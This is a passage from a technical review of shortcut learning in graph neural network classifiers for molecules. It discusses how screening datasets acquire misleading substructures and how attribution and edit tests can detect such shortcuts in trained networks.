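| SIMBA | 88.3% | 72.7% | 78.6% | 71.1% |
| DMPRP | 85.1% | 75.6% | 74.4% | 73.4% |

The results on these two datasets give little support to the objection to SOLT-GNN. On D&D, SOLT-GNN scored 5 points below GIN on large proteins but almost 8 points above it on small ones, and overall accuracy rose from 69.7% to 75.2%. On Frankenstein, it did at least as well as GIN on both large and small graphs. Chen and colleagues do not report the class proportions among large and small graphs. If most large proteins belong to one class, size is a shortcut, which could explain part of GIN's 18-point gap on D&D.

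On ogbg-molhiv, a larger molecular benchmark, DMPRP raised the AUROC for small molecules from 0.617 to 0.700. Without edge features, it scored only 0.618. There is no result for a GIN explicitly given the same edge features, so the gain may come from the bond information rather than from patterns learned on large molecules.

Another test by Chen and colleagues suggests that size is an imperfect measure of structural richness. They used 50 small, dense molecules and 50 large, sparse ones. Transferring patterns from the small molecules to the large ones gave an overall accuracy of 71.5%, compared with 64.7% for the usual transfer from large to small. If the usual 20% of graphs was used for testing, each run had only 20 test molecules, so the difference is between one and two molecules. Neither direction addresses M′, which can be scarce among molecules of every size.

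## How do real graph datasets acquire misleading substructures?

The way people collect molecules for a screening dataset can unintentionally create shortcuts. Chemists test a large library of compounds against a biological target, usually a protein, and find a few that are active. They then make variants of the best ones. The inactive molecules may come from the same tests or from an unrelated catalogue. The split into training and test sets then affects whether anyone will notice a shortcut.

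### Few active molecules

ogbg-molhiv contains 41,127 molecules, according to *Can Graph Neural Networks Count Substructures?* (2020), and its labels record whether each one inhibits HIV replication. About 3.5% do. Tox21 consists of twelve toxicity tests, for which Wallach and Heifets (2017), in *Most Ligand-Based Classification Benchmarks Reward Memorization Rather than Generalization*, give approximate class sizes. They also describe MUV, a benchmark with 17 targets. LIT-PCBA covers 15 protein targets, and its class sizes come from Huang, Knight and Naprienko (2025), in *Data Leakage and Redundancy in the LIT-PCBA Benchmark*.

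| Dataset | Active | Inactive |
|---|---|---|
| MUTAG | 125 | 63 |
| Tox21, per test | about 200 to 1,000 | about 6,000 to 9,000 |
| ogbg-molhiv | about 1,400 | about 39,700 |
| MUV, per target | 30 | 15,000 |
| LIT-PCBA, target ALDH1 | 5,363 | 101,874 |
| LIT-PCBA, target ADRB2 | 17 | 311,748 |

The ratio of inactive to active molecules in Tox21 varies by test. For a version without duplicates, *Understanding Isomorphism Bias in Graph Data Sets* (Ivanov, Sviridov and Burnaev, 2019) reports 2,700 inactive and 602 active molecules in one test (ARE), a ratio of 4.5. Another test (PPAR-gamma) has 3,757 inactive and 120 active molecules, a ratio of 31. The Open Graph Benchmark's version combines the tests into one set of 7,831 molecules, according to *Identifying Semantic Component for Robust Molecular Property Prediction* (2023).

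Hackstein and Bender's argument implies that having so few active molecules does not by itself create many perfect shortcuts. The training set for ADRB2 has only 13 active molecules, but almost any common substructure that those 13 shared by coincidence would also appear in some of the 233,957 inactive ones. The risk of a perfect shortcut is greater when the active molecules are related.

### Active molecules from the same series

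Drug discovery normally produces related active molecules. According to Wallach and Heifets, most molecules that chemists test early in a project are inactive, and they then make many variants of the few active ones. The variants usually share a scaffold, meaning the rings and the chains that link them. If one such series dominates, the active class has within-class structural imbalance, and the scaffold may also be a shortcut. Inactive variants make the shortcut less likely because they have the same scaffold.

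Chemists' habits also leave traces in molecules. Blevins and Quigley (2025), in *Clever Hans in Chemistry*, used ChEMBL, a public database of published measurements, to train a classifier that predicts a molecule's author from its structure. The classifier used boosted decision trees, and its input was a fingerprint, a list of the small atom neighbourhoods in a molecule. It chose among 1,815 prolific authors, and any author of the relevant paper counted as correct. Its top prediction was correct for 27% of the molecules, and its top five included a correct author for 60%. The test molecules had different scaffolds from the training molecules, so the classifier must have relied on more than reused scaffolds.

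Blevins and Quigley then predicted activity from only the 1,815 author probabilities and the identity of the protein. This model had an average AUC-ROC of 0.652, compared with 0.656 for one that used the fingerprint and the protein, and 0.517 for one that used molecular weight and the protein. They conclude that much of what such models appear to learn about chemistry could instead be information about which authors work on which proteins.

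The comparison is weaker than it looks because the author probabilities are derived from the molecular structure. Simple models could recover individual fingerprint entries from these probabilities with a median AUC-ROC of about 0.9, so the activity model indirectly had much of the structure, possibly including the substructures that determine activity. A better control would replace the authors with the same number of groups of structurally similar molecules, formed without regard to authorship. If the probabilities of belonging to these groups predicted activity equally well, authorship would not be the explanation. The result does show that models can predict authorship from structure, so they could use it as a shortcut. How much a model with the full structure relies on authorship remains unknown.

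### Inactive molecules chosen by another rule

Some datasets use decoys, which are molecules that the builders assume are inactive without testing them. DUD-E, a widely used collection, has 22,886 active molecules for 102 proteins, and more than a million decoys. Its builders chose decoys with physical properties similar to those of the actives, so that a model could not separate the classes by a property such as weight. To avoid decoys that were really active, they ranked the candidates for each active molecule by structural similarity to it and discarded the most similar 75%.

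This second rule removes counterexamples. If we replaced the inactive molecules in the running example with decoys unlike the active ones, few or none of the decoys would have ring R, and the chance that a molecule with the ring is active would rise from 31% to almost 100%.

Chen, Cruz and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden bias in the DUD-E dataset leads to misleading performance*, examined what a model can learn from such data, using a convolutional network that takes a three-dimensional grid of atoms as input, not a graph network. When they trained and tested it on one protein at a time, it had an average AUC-ROC of 0.98. Training it with a single dummy atom in place of the protein changed this by only 0.001 on average. They infer that the network had learned from the molecules alone, not from how those molecules fit the protein.

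For graph classification, that finding is not alarming in itself. A graph classifier normally receives only the molecule, and with one protein per model, the protein is the same in every example, so good predictions could reflect real chemistry. A test across proteins is more informative, because there is no chemical reason why a model trained on one protein should identify molecules that bind to an unrelated one. Chen and colleagues ran this test with the original decoys, and again with decoys known to be active against other proteins. The table gives the average AUC-ROC of the models given only the molecule.

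| Protein in the test | Original decoys | Other proteins' actives as decoys |
|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 0.983 | 0.927 |
| Similar function | 0.835 | 0.682 |
| Different function | 0.618 | 0.500 |

On unrelated proteins, the models beat chance only with the original decoys. The 0.118 difference is good evidence that the models had learned to recognize DUD-E decoys. The score on the same protein fell much less, which Chen and colleagues attribute to similarities among its active molecules. Those similarities could be an irrelevant shared scaffold or the substructure that binds to the protein, and the experiment cannot distinguish the two.

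Chen and colleagues also highlight the enzyme COMT. Eleven models trained on unrelated proteins separated its actives from its decoys with an AUC-ROC above 0.9. The averages are better evidence than these extremes. Even with the replacement decoys, scores on unrelated proteins had a standard deviation of 0.165, so some would be very high without any bias from the decoys.

Decoys that resemble the active molecules more closely would supply counterexamples, but more of them might really be active. *Generating property-matched decoy molecules using deep learning* introduces DeepCoy, which designs decoys to match the physical properties of the actives more closely. For the DUD-E proteins, the new decoys had an average structural similarity to the actives of 0.26, compared with 0.25 for the original decoys. This suggests that DeepCoy does not increase the risk of mislabelled decoys. But if the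 new decoys are about as dissimilar to the actives as the old ones, a model may still be able to identify the actives by a scaffold that is typical of them.

### Test molecules that resemble training molecules

Wallach and Heifets proposed a measure, called AVE bias, of how much more closely held-out molecules resemble training molecules of their own class than those of the other class. It uses the Tanimoto similarity of two molecules, which is the number of fingerprint features they share divided by the number that at least one of them has. The bias is

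$$B = (AA - AI) + (II - IA).$$

$AA$ is, in effect, the average similarity between a held-out active molecule and the nearest active molecule in the training set, and $AI$ is its average similarity to the nearest inactive one. $II$ and $IA$ are the corresponding averages for held-out inactive molecules. A high $B$ means that the nearest training molecule usually has the same label as the held-out one, so a model can do well by copying that label.

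Only the sum of the two brackets is meaningful when the classes are unequal in size. Each MUV training set had about 20 active and 10,000 inactive molecules, so almost any molecule, whatever its class, will have a closer neighbour among the inactive ones. This lowers the first bracket and raises the second by roughly the same amount. For MUV, the first bracket was negative for every target and the second was about 0.4. Wallach and Heifets interpret the second value as a sign that the inactive molecules are easy to classify, but the class imbalance also raises it.

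In seven widely used benchmarks and a test on data from the drug company Merck, $B$ correlated with the scores of four standard classifiers, none of which was a graph network. On 560 targets from ChEMBL, it accounted for 71% of the variation in a random forest's AUC-ROC. Wallach and Heifets consider memorisation the most likely explanation, but the same correlation would appear if similar molecules really do have similar activity, as chemists commonly assume. A high $B$ shows that a model could do well by memorising, but doesn't show whether a particular model did.

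Their baselines with restricted input are harder to dismiss. Across the 560 targets, a random forest had an average AUC-ROC of 0.85 with fingerprints and 0.78 with only atom counts and a few overall properties, such as the number of ring systems. Those inputs do not specify which atoms are bonded to each other, so they cannot identify a particular substructure that determines the label. Some of the properties may affect activity, so flaws in the data may not account for all of the 0.78.

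For another baseline, Wallach and Heifets trained models for a protein without any of its active molecules. They substituted molecules active against a different protein, after removing any that closely resembled the real actives. They expected an AUC-ROC of 0.5, but a random forest averaged 0.59. The active test molecules came from Merck's internal data and the inactive ones from ChEMBL, so differences between the two collections may have contributed to this result.

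LIT-PCBA was designed to avoid these problems. It uses molecules that had tested inactive instead of decoys, and splits the data by a procedure meant to reduce AVE bias. Huang and colleagues nevertheless found that a baseline with no learned parameters does well on it. The baseline ranks each held-out molecule by its similarity to the closest active molecule in the training set. The top 1% of its ranking contained a median of 4.15 times as many active molecules as a random 1% would, over the 15 targets. Two leading methods that compare molecules in three dimensions had exactly the same median.

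The three medians match exactly largely because the sample is small. They all come from the same target, MTORC1, which has 24 held-out active molecules, and a score of 4.15 means that one of the 24 was in the top 1%. The mean scores were 4.35 for the baseline, and 4.66 and 5.21 for the other methods. The baseline, which only looks up similar molecules, therefore came close to the other methods but did not match them.

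Leakage, meaning overlap between the training and held-out sets, explains only part of the baseline's success. Huang and colleagues found 2,491 inactive molecules that appeared in both if differences in three-dimensional arrangement are ignored, which is less than 1% of the about 656,000 inactive entries in the held-out sets. They also found more than 350 pairs of very similar active molecules across the split, but 323 of those pairs belong to ALDH1. They list no such pair for the target VDR, yet the baseline scored 7.27 there. It must have used weaker similarities for VDR, and these may reflect real chemistry.

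### Audits that used graph networks

The audits described so far did not train message-passing networks, but such networks could detect the patterns they found. Most of these tests used the ECFP4 fingerprint, which records each atom's surroundings up to two bonds away, and two message-passing layers gather similar information. There is less evidence that trained graph networks rely on these patterns.

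Ivanov and colleagues looked for duplicates in 54 graph datasets. When they compared only the connections between atoms, 42% of the graphs in MUTAG had a duplicate. When the atom types also had to match, the share fell to 19%. In NCI1, it fell from 12.7% to 0.4%.

The copies had little effect on GIN's score. On MUTAG, GIN correctly classified 84.0% of the test graphs that had a copy in the training set, compared with 82.9% of all test graphs. Leaving out the copies would have lowered its accuracy by less than a percentage point. Ivanov and colleagues warn that duplicates could inflate accuracy by up to 5 points, but they got this estimate by replacing the model's prediction with the training copy's label wherever the copies agree. This raised GIN's accuracy from 82.9% to 86.7%, a gain the network had not already obtained by memorising the copies.

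IMDB-BINARY, a dataset outside chemistry, has a different flaw. Each of its 1,000 graphs represents the network of collaborators around an actor, and the label is a film genre. The nodes have no features, so a classifier can use only the connections. However, 58% of the graphs have an identical copy, and 32% belong to a set of identical graphs with conflicting labels, so no classifier can label them all correctly. The connections do not determine the genre of these graphs, so any pattern a classifier uses for them can at best be correlated with genre.

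In other datasets, the connections may be unnecessary. Bechler-Speicher and colleagues' network did better without edges on Proteins and Enzymes, and *No Metric to Rule Them All* (2025) cites further evidence that models can solve some graph tasks without them. It proposes disturbing either the connections or the node features of a dataset to see whether both matter. *Measuring Structure in Graph Benchmark Datasets Using Graph Invariants* (2026) describes each graph by a set of structural measurements and examines how relevant these are to the task. Such checks are useful before any study of shortcuts, because if removing the connections does not lower accuracy, a high score is no evidence that a network has found the arrangement of atoms that determines the label. *Position* (2025) argues more broadly that many graph datasets cover narrow fields or problems of doubtful practical value.

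### What a scaffold split changes

A scaffold split puts all molecules with the same scaffold in the same subset, so the test molecules have scaffolds that did not occur in training. *Open Graph Benchmark* (2020) uses this split for ogbg-molhiv, where the best GIN had an AUC-ROC of 77.1% with the scaffold split and 82.7% with a random split. On its version of Tox21, the best GIN had 77.6% with the scaffold split and 86.0% with a random split.

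Such a split can expose a shortcut without removing it from the training data. Suppose that, in the running example, all 260 molecules with ring R share one scaffold, which goes to the training set. The test set consists of 200 of the other molecules, with the same ratio of active to inactive as all molecules without the ring.

| | Training, with R | Training, without R | Test, with R | Test, without R |
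|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active | 80 | 15 | 0 | 5 |
| Inactive | 180 | 525 | 0 | 195 |

The rule "active if R" misses all five active test molecules, though its accuracy is still 97.5%, while "active if M" identifies all five. But the ring still occurs in 84% of the active training molecules and only 26% of the inactive ones, so training encourages a network to learn it about as much as before. The split has also caused label shift, since the training set has 7.4 inactive molecules for every active one and the test set has 39.

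If molecules containing a particular ring have several different scaffolds, a scaffold split may place some of them on each side. The ring can then predict activity in the test set as well, and a model that relies on it will score higher. Side chains are not part of the scaffold, so a scaffold split does not separate molecules with a particular side chain, such as a nitro group, from those without it. Blevins and Quigley detected author traits across a scaffold split, which shows that such regularities can be strong. They recommend splits in which no author appears on both sides.

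The drop from 82.7% to 77.1% on ogbg-molhiv therefore does not measure how much GIN relied on shortcuts. Unfamiliar molecules may be harder to classify for other reasons, as unfamiliar bases were in the motif datasets. Also, a shortcut that works on both sides of the split does not contribute to the drop.

Scaffold splits also leave many test molecules similar to training molecules. In *Lo-Hi*, Steshin (2023) found that 56% of the test molecules in a scaffold split of the HIV data from MoleculeNet, another benchmark collection, had a Tanimoto similarity above 0.4 to at least one training molecule. The cutoff comes from a study in which 143 experts from drug regulators judged pairs of molecules, and about half considered pairs at this level dissimilar.

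To enforce the cutoff, Steshin linked every pair of molecules whose similarity exceeded it. About 95% of the molecules were then connected, directly or through others, so the data could not be split cleanly without discarding some. Deleting every test molecule that was too similar to a training molecule would have removed 5,851 molecules, or 14.2% of the HIV data. Steshin's algorithm looks for the smallest set of molecules whose removal breaks the links, and it discarded only 1,598. The algorithm ignores labels, so it may discard similar molecules with opposite labels, which are useful counterexamples. As with a scaffold split, correlations within the training set can remain.

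Splitting by date does not reliably solve this problem. Wallach and Heifets point out that the later molecules in a project are often variants of actives from its early phase, so a model trained on the early molecules and tested on the later ones can still score well by recognizing the series.

### Removing and adding molecules

Changing the training set can weaken a shortcut or strengthen it. Removing duplicates keeps a repeated graph from counting several times in training and from appearing in both the training and test sets, but the effect depends on what counts as a duplicate. In their cleaned datasets, Ivanov and colleagues treat two molecules as copies if their connections match, even if their atoms differ. They keep one copy if all the copies have the same label and remove them all if the labels conflict.

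This rule can delete two molecules that share a skeleton but have opposite labels because their atoms differ. Such a pair is direct evidence that the skeleton does not determine the label. In the ARE test of Tox21, 26% of the graphs share a skeleton with a graph that has the opposite label, but only 4% do when the atoms must also match. Most of these conflicts therefore come from chemically different molecules, and removing them makes the skeleton look like a more reliable predictor of the label than it is.

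Balanced subsampling removes majority graphs until the classes are equal in size. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Comprehensive Survey on Imbalanced Data Learning* that removing graphs at random can discard valuable data. To show what may be lost in the running example, the table compares a random selection of 100 inactive molecules with two other changes that make the ring uninformative.

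| Training set | Active, with and without R | Inactive, with and without R | Chance of activity with R | Chance of activity without R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 80 and 20 | 180 and 720 | 31% | 3% |
| Random subsample (expected) | 80 and 20 | 20 and 80 | 80% | 20% |
| Matched subsample | 80 and 20 | 180 and 45 | 31% | 31% |
| 300 added actives without R | 80 and 320 | 180 and 720 | 31% | 31% |

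Random subsampling leaves α at 0.8, but it removes 160 of the 180 inactive molecules with the ring, which contradict "active if R". Molecules with the ring are now more than 50% likely to be active, so a network that has learned only the ring would label them active. The remaining 20 counterexamples are also easier to memorise. According to *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, networks with very many parameters are especially prone to shortcuts because they can memorise the exceptions instead of learning the relevant feature.

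When counterexamples are rare, random selection can remove all of them. If only 9 of the 900 inactive molecules had the ring, a random selection of 100 of those inactive molecules would include none with the ring about a third of the time. Every remaining molecule with the ring would then be active.

More selective methods can make the problem better or worse. Some remove the majority example from each Tomek link, a pair of examples from different classes that are each other's nearest neighbours. In a molecular dataset, this deletes inactive molecules that closely resemble active ones, which may include those that share an irrelevant scaffold with them. NearMiss-1 does roughly the opposite. It keeps the majority examples that are closest on average to their nearest minority neighbours, so it should retain more counterexamples. Gao and colleagues describe both as general methods, and their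 description does not show how either affects shortcuts in graph networks.

The matched subsample in the table keeps all 180 inactive molecules with the ring and 45 without it, so the ring is present in 80% of each class. This still discards 675 inactive molecules, and it requires knowing beforehand that the ring is a shortcut. Matching also balances only the properties that are matched. DUD-E's decoys match the actives in physical properties, but their structure still distinguishes them from the actives.

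Adding counterexamples avoids discarding data, but they may be hard to obtain. In the example, removing the correlation would take 300 new active molecules without the ring, three times the number of actives already in the dataset. More variants from the same series would not help if they also contained the ring. Using inactive molecules instead would take 2,700 new ones, all with the ring. Chemists could also remove the ring from known active molecules, but they would have to test each modified molecule, because the change might affect its activity.

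## How can a shortcut be detected in a trained classifier, and corrected?

Suppose a chemist has trained a network on the 1,000 molecules of the running example and wants to know whether it relies on ring R. The chemist can compare the network's accuracy on a biased and an unbiased test set, or add the ring to a molecule, or remove it, and see whether the prediction changes. The chemist can also use an attribution method, which scores each atom's contribution to the prediction. The results can disagree because each test measures something different.

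### Comparing two test sets

The accuracy of the rule "active if R" falls from 80% on a biased test set to 50% on an unbiased one. If the sets differ only in how the ring is distributed, the drop means the predictions depend on the ring or on something that accompanies it. The drop does not show which atoms matter or why the network classified a particular molecule as it did.

Predicted labels can hide a shortcut. The network that gives molecules a 31% probability of being active with the ring and 3% without it labels every molecule inactive, so its reliance on the ring shows only in its AUC-ROC, which falls from 0.8 to 0.5.

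One can get an unbiased estimate from the existing molecules by computing the accuracy in each of the four groups and giving the two groups in a class equal weight. But a random tenth of the 1,000 molecules includes only about two active molecules without the ring, so a single error changes that group's accuracy by 50 percentage points. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (Delzer and Bender, 2026) reports the same problem with image classifiers, where the validation sets contained too few minority examples for reliable tuning.

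A drop in accuracy is also misleading if the test sets differ in some other way. In *Learning from shortcut*, Yue, Liu and colleagues (2025) ran the comparison on Spurious-Motif with a GCN and a GIN. Both were almost 100% accurate on biased test graphs and much less accurate on unbiased ones, and they attribute the drop to reliance on the base. But correlation with the base can explain only a limited drop. If a network scores 98% on a set in which 90% of the graphs have the matching base, it must classify at least 80% of the others correctly. It would therefore score at least 87% on an unbiased set of otherwise similar graphs. Any larger drop must have another cause, such as the bigger graphs in the original Spurious-Motif test set.

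### Adding and removing the ring

Adding ring R to a molecule that lacks it changes the prediction of the rule "active if R" but not that of "active if M". In the network that assigns 31% and 3%, adding the ring raises the probability of "active" from 3% to 31%, but the label remains "inactive", so one should record probabilities as well as labels. A change proves that the output for that molecule depends on the edit. If the same change appears in many molecules, the network probably relies on the ring in general.

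An edit can affect more than the substructure of interest. For example, a molecule might have a six-atom ring and 24 other atoms, three of which form motif M. Under a mean readout, deleting the ring raises the motif's value from 3/30 = 0.10 to 3/24 = 0.125. The prediction can therefore change even if the network gives the ring no weight.

Deletion can also produce a graph unlike any in the training set. If the ring connects two parts of the molecule, removing it leaves two separate fragments. The remaining atoms may also have an impossible number of bonds. The network's response may then reflect how unusual the graph is rather than the missing ring. *Contrastive Graph Neural Network Explanation* (2020) points out that removing even one node or edge can change a graph drastically, and argues that explanations should use only graphs that fit the training distribution.

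In *Explaining the Explainers in Graph Neural Networks*, Longa, Azzolin and colleagues (2022) show how much the graph around a motif can affect classification. They trained networks to count star-shaped motifs attached to a random graph, with one class for one star, another for two, and a third for three or four. When given the stars alone, every network put every graph in the class for three or four stars. The test cannot show whether the networks had used the random graph as evidence or simply failed on graphs without one.

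A safer edit replaces ring R with another six-atom group that is common in the training set and equally frequent in both classes. This keeps the number of atoms constant and can keep the molecule in one piece. Automated edits can produce graphs unlike those in the dataset. In *Beyond Edge Deletion* (2026), a method called XPlore searched for edits that turn trees into graphs with cycles and vice versa. It produced typical cyclic graphs from trees, but when it started from cyclic graphs, it sometimes failed to produce anything like the dataset's trees. A rival method also failed at times.

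### Scoring the atoms

Attribution avoids cutting up the molecule. The simplest version, saliency, measures how strongly the output responds to a tiny change in each atom's features. Integrated gradients, which *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) introduced, adds up such responses along a path from a blank input $x'$ to the actual input $x$. If $F$ is the predicted probability, feature $i$ gets the score

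$$\mathrm{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F\big(x' + t\,(x-x')\big)}{\partial x_i}\,dt.$$

The scores add up to $F(x) - F(x')$. Suppose a network uses only the ring and assigns a blank molecule the same 3% as a molecule without the ring. For a molecule with the ring, the scores then add up to 0.28. Atoms outside the ring get zero, and if the six ring atoms contribute equally, each gets about 0.047.

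Attribution can only score atoms that are present, and the scores depend on what the network predicts for a blank input. For a molecule without the ring, the scores sum to zero, even though the network predicts "inactive" because the ring is absent. If the network instead gave the blank molecule a 10% chance of being active, the scores would sum to −0.07, spread over atoms that have nothing to do with the ring.

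Attribution can still reveal faults. When *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* applied it to a molecular network, several atoms in one molecule had identical scores despite having different neighbours. Because of a design flaw, the network did not fully combine information about atoms with information about pairs of atoms, so all atoms of the same element with the same numbers and types of bonds contributed equally, whatever they were bonded to.

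### Checking networks against known rules

McCloskey, Taly and colleagues (2018), in *Using Attribution to Decode Dataset Bias in Neural Network Models for Chemistry*, tested whether accurate networks had learned the correct substructures. They wrote 16 rules, such as "contains a fluoride and a carbonyl", and labelled real molecules accordingly. For each rule, they used 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent fragments, so the fragments in a rule were uncorrelated. They then trained a graph convolution network and a message-passing network on each set and scored the atoms with integrated gradients.

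Their attribution-AUC is the probability that an atom in a required fragment scores higher than an atom outside it. For fragments that must be absent, they reverse the signs. A value of 1 means the scores isolate the rule perfectly, and random scores give 0.5. The table shows five of the 16 rules.

| Rule | Graph convolution: model AUC | Attribution-AUC | Message passing: model AUC | Attribution-AUC |
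|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phenyl | 0.995 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.99 |
| Naphthalene and no primary amine | 0.999 | 0.89 | 1.0 | 0.77 |
| Fluoride and carbonyl | 1.0 | 0.77 | 1.0 | 0.61 |
| Primary amine, ether and phenyl | 0.995 | 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Unbranched alkane, primary amine, carbonyl and no ether | 0.996 | 0.76 | 0.98 | 0.62 |

A low attribution-AUC could mean that the network had learned the wrong rule or that the attribution method was poor. To find out which, McCloskey and colleagues edited molecules at the atoms with unexpected attribution scores. One molecule satisfied the rule "primary amine, ether and phenyl", and the network gave it a probability of 0.97. After they inserted a carbon next to the amine, the probability fell to 0.20, although the molecule still satisfied the rule. They found at least one such edit for every rule without a high attribution-AUC. This is good evidence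 that the scores reflected real weaknesses in the networks, but it would be stronger if the same search failed for the rules with a high attribution-AUC.

McCloskey and colleagues also tested a hypothesis about what makes molecules bind to the protein ADRB2, using molecules from DUD-E. The rule required a benzene ring and a two-carbon chain attached to a charged nitrogen. Under this rule, 934 molecules were positive and 14,290 were negative, and each training batch contained equal numbers of both. The network's AUC was 1.0, but its attribution-AUC was 0.11. Only the nitrogen group consistently had high attribution scores. The rule involves nine atoms, so if the nitrogen ranked first and the other eight ranked below all the remaining atoms, the attribution-AUC would be 1/9, or 0.11. When they changed a molecule slightly so that it broke the rule, the network still predicted binding with a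 probability of 0.995. Balancing the classes did not stop the network from relying on the nitrogen group, presumably because few negative molecules had that group without the rest of the rule.

McCloskey and colleagues recommend this procedure for real data, but it requires training a new network on the invented labels. A bad result shows that a network of that design can learn the wrong rule from these molecules, but not what a network trained on the original labels has learned.

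### When the explanation misses the planted motif

An explanation can miss the planted motif and still be correct. Faber and colleagues argue this in *When Comparing to Ground Truth is Wrong*, and Khan and Mobaraki (2023) list the main difficulties as bias, redundant evidence, weak networks and architectures that do not match the task. In the running example, a network may predict "inactive" by default, without evidence. If a molecule contains motif M twice, one copy may be enough for the prediction, so removing the other changes nothing. A weak network may never have learned M, and a network with a mismatched architecture may detect M through some side effect.

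Part of the motif may also be enough to predict the label. Many synthetic datasets use a house, which is a square with a triangle on top. *Demystifying Graph Neural Network Explanations* (2021) found that, for several types of nodes in one such dataset, the square or the triangle alone predicted the label almost as well as the whole house. An explanation that highlights only the triangle may then be correct, even though it omits the rest of the house. A poor explanation can also look correct, because some benchmarks are so easy that randomly chosen nodes or edges can recover the planted motif, according to *Evaluating Explainability for Graph Neural Networks* (2022).

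Fontanesi, Micheli and Podda (2024), in *XAI and Bias of Deep Graph Networks*, found such a side effect in three benchmarks. In one, BA2grid, the positive graphs are random graphs with a 3 × 3 grid attached, and the negative graphs have no grid. The grid raises the average number of neighbours per node, which is at most 1.93 in negative graphs and at least 2.20 in positive ones. A classifier can therefore separate the classes with a cutoff on this average, without detecting the grid's shape.

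A GIN, a graph convolution network and a graph echo state network, whose message-passing weights stay untrained, all classified every graph correctly. The table shows how well the attribution scores matched the grid and how well they matched the nodes with more than three neighbours, which push the average up. A value of 1 is a perfect match. Class activation mapping (CAM) splits the final score into contributions from individual nodes.

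| BA2grid | Grid: integrated gradients | Grid: CAM | Many neighbours: integrated gradients | Many neighbours: CAM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Echo state network | 0.81 | 0.81 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| GIN | 0.86 | 0.95 | 1.00 | 0.82 |
| Graph convolution | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.73 |

CAM and integrated gradients both indicate that the echo state network used the number of neighbours. For GIN, CAM assigns more importance to the grid, while integrated gradients assigns more to the well-connected nodes. Fontanesi and colleagues trust CAM here because gradients with respect to meaningless, constant node features may be larger at nodes with many neighbours. That is plausible, but the conclusion about GIN then depends on the choice of attribution method.

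### Recognising only one class

In the running example, the correct rule classifies molecules with motif M as active and all others as inactive. Longa and colleagues call a network lazy if it uses this kind of rule even though both classes have distinctive features. In one of their datasets, every graph contains a house whose nodes are all blue in one class and all green in the other. For each combination of network and explanation method, only one class had explanations that both matched the coloured house and reproduced the prediction. Some networks seemed to have learned blue and others green. This evidence is indirect, because noisy explanations could produce the same result. Fontanesi and colleagues tested three networks on a similar dataset, and the explanations from integrated gradients and CAM both matched the coloured houses with average scores of about 0.95 or more. Such high averages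 would be surprising if those networks had used only one colour.

Shortcuts are harder to find when the network predicts a class by default. An attribution method still has to distribute its scores over some nodes, so an auditor may mistake arbitrary background nodes for a shortcut.

Since the house classes differ only in colour, class imbalance is not necessary for laziness. It may still encourage it. Suppose the 100 active molecules contain M and the 900 inactive ones contain another motif, Q. In the simplified final layer used earlier, the initial pull is +50 on the weight of M, −450 on that of Q and −400 on the general tendency to predict "active". The last pull is always the sum of the other two, because every molecule contains exactly one of the motifs. If the weights $m$, $q$ and $b$ (for the general tendency) start at zero and training takes small steps, then $b = m + q$ throughout.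 The score of an active molecule is

$$b + m = 2m + q.$$

This score is negative at first. When it reaches zero and the network starts to label active molecules correctly, Q's weight is twice as large as M's. With equal classes, the two weights would always be the same size. Imbalance therefore makes the network depend more on the majority's motif, and the network infers activity partly from the absence of Q. In this model, the difference fades slowly with further training.

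None of these experiments varied the class sizes to test this, but suitable data exist. Fontanesi, Micheli and colleagues (2025), in *A method for the systematic generation of graph XAI benchmarks*, derived 15 benchmarks from real molecules, all with fairly balanced classes. Five of them have a deciding motif for each class, while the other ten have a deciding motif for only one class. Removing graphs from one class in those five benchmarks would show whether networks stop using that class's motif.

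### Are graph explanations faithful?

An explanation is faithful if it identifies the parts of the graph that the network actually used. A common check keeps only those parts and tests whether the prediction stays the same, but this again creates graphs unlike those in the training data. *Robust Surrogate Modeling for Explainable Graph Neural Networks* (2025) varied the weights of the edges inside and outside the annotated explanation. An ordinary GCN was accurate only when both sets of edges had large weights, and its accuracy fell sharply when only the explanation remained. On MUTAG, however, it also stayed accurate when the explanation's edges had small weights and the others had large ones. The paper suggests that the network used spurious background structures, but the background may also contain atoms that affect mutagenicity and are missing from the annotations.

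Some networks produce their own explanations. One part selects a subgraph and another classifies it, so the explanation seems faithful by design. *GNN Explanations that do not Explain and How to find Them* (Azzolin, Teso and colleagues, 2026) shows that such networks can reach the best possible accuracy with explanations unrelated to how they infer the labels. For example, the selecting part could recognise M but pass on only an oxygen atom for every active molecule and a carbon atom for every inactive one. The classifier could then predict every label correctly from these atoms, although neither atom determines the label. The paper also shows that most measures of faithfulness can fail to detect such explanations.

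### Penalising the wrong nodes

Once a test has exposed a shortcut, one can change the data or the training. For image classifiers, Delzer and Bender found that adding counterfactual examples was the most consistently effective correction. For graphs, Younesian and colleagues developed XIGL, in which a person marks the nodes that should matter and training penalises sensitivity to the others. With $y_c = 1$ for the correct class and 0 otherwise, the loss for one graph is

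$$L = -\sum_c y_c \log p_c + \lambda\,\frac{\sum_v (1-e_v)\,s_v^2}{\sum_v s_v^2}.$$

The first term is ordinary cross-entropy. In the second, $e_v$ is 1 for relevant nodes and 0 for others, $s_v$ is the gradient of the summed log-probabilities with respect to node $v$, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The fraction is the share of squared sensitivity on irrelevant nodes. If each of the six atoms of ring R has a gradient of 1, each of the three atoms of M has a gradient of 2, and all others have zero, the penalty is 6/(6 + 12) = 1/3. Dividing by the total prevents the network from reducing the penalty by shrinking all gradients together.

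This formula gives the network no training signal for classes defined by the absence of a pattern. An inactive molecule without M has no relevant atoms, so the fraction is always 1. In the running example, the 180 inactive molecules with ring R would therefore provide no correction through the penalty. Both of Younesian and colleagues' datasets avoid this problem because every class has its own deciding pattern.

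One dataset consists of the random graphs with purple and cyan nodes. The other, CPatchMNIST, turns handwritten digits into graphs and colours patches in two corners according to the digit. In the test set, the patch colours are random. The table gives accuracy in percent, with standard deviations over five runs, when every training graph had annotations.

| | Random graphs, ordinary | Random graphs, XIGL | Digits, ordinary | Digits, XIGL |
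|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 60.4 ± 11.4 | 71.2 ± 20.7 | 26.3 ± 12.6 | 30.6 ± 2.9 |
| GIN | 52.9 ± 4.2 | 74.2 ± 21.2 | 0.20 ± 0.12 | 33.4 ± 1.1 |
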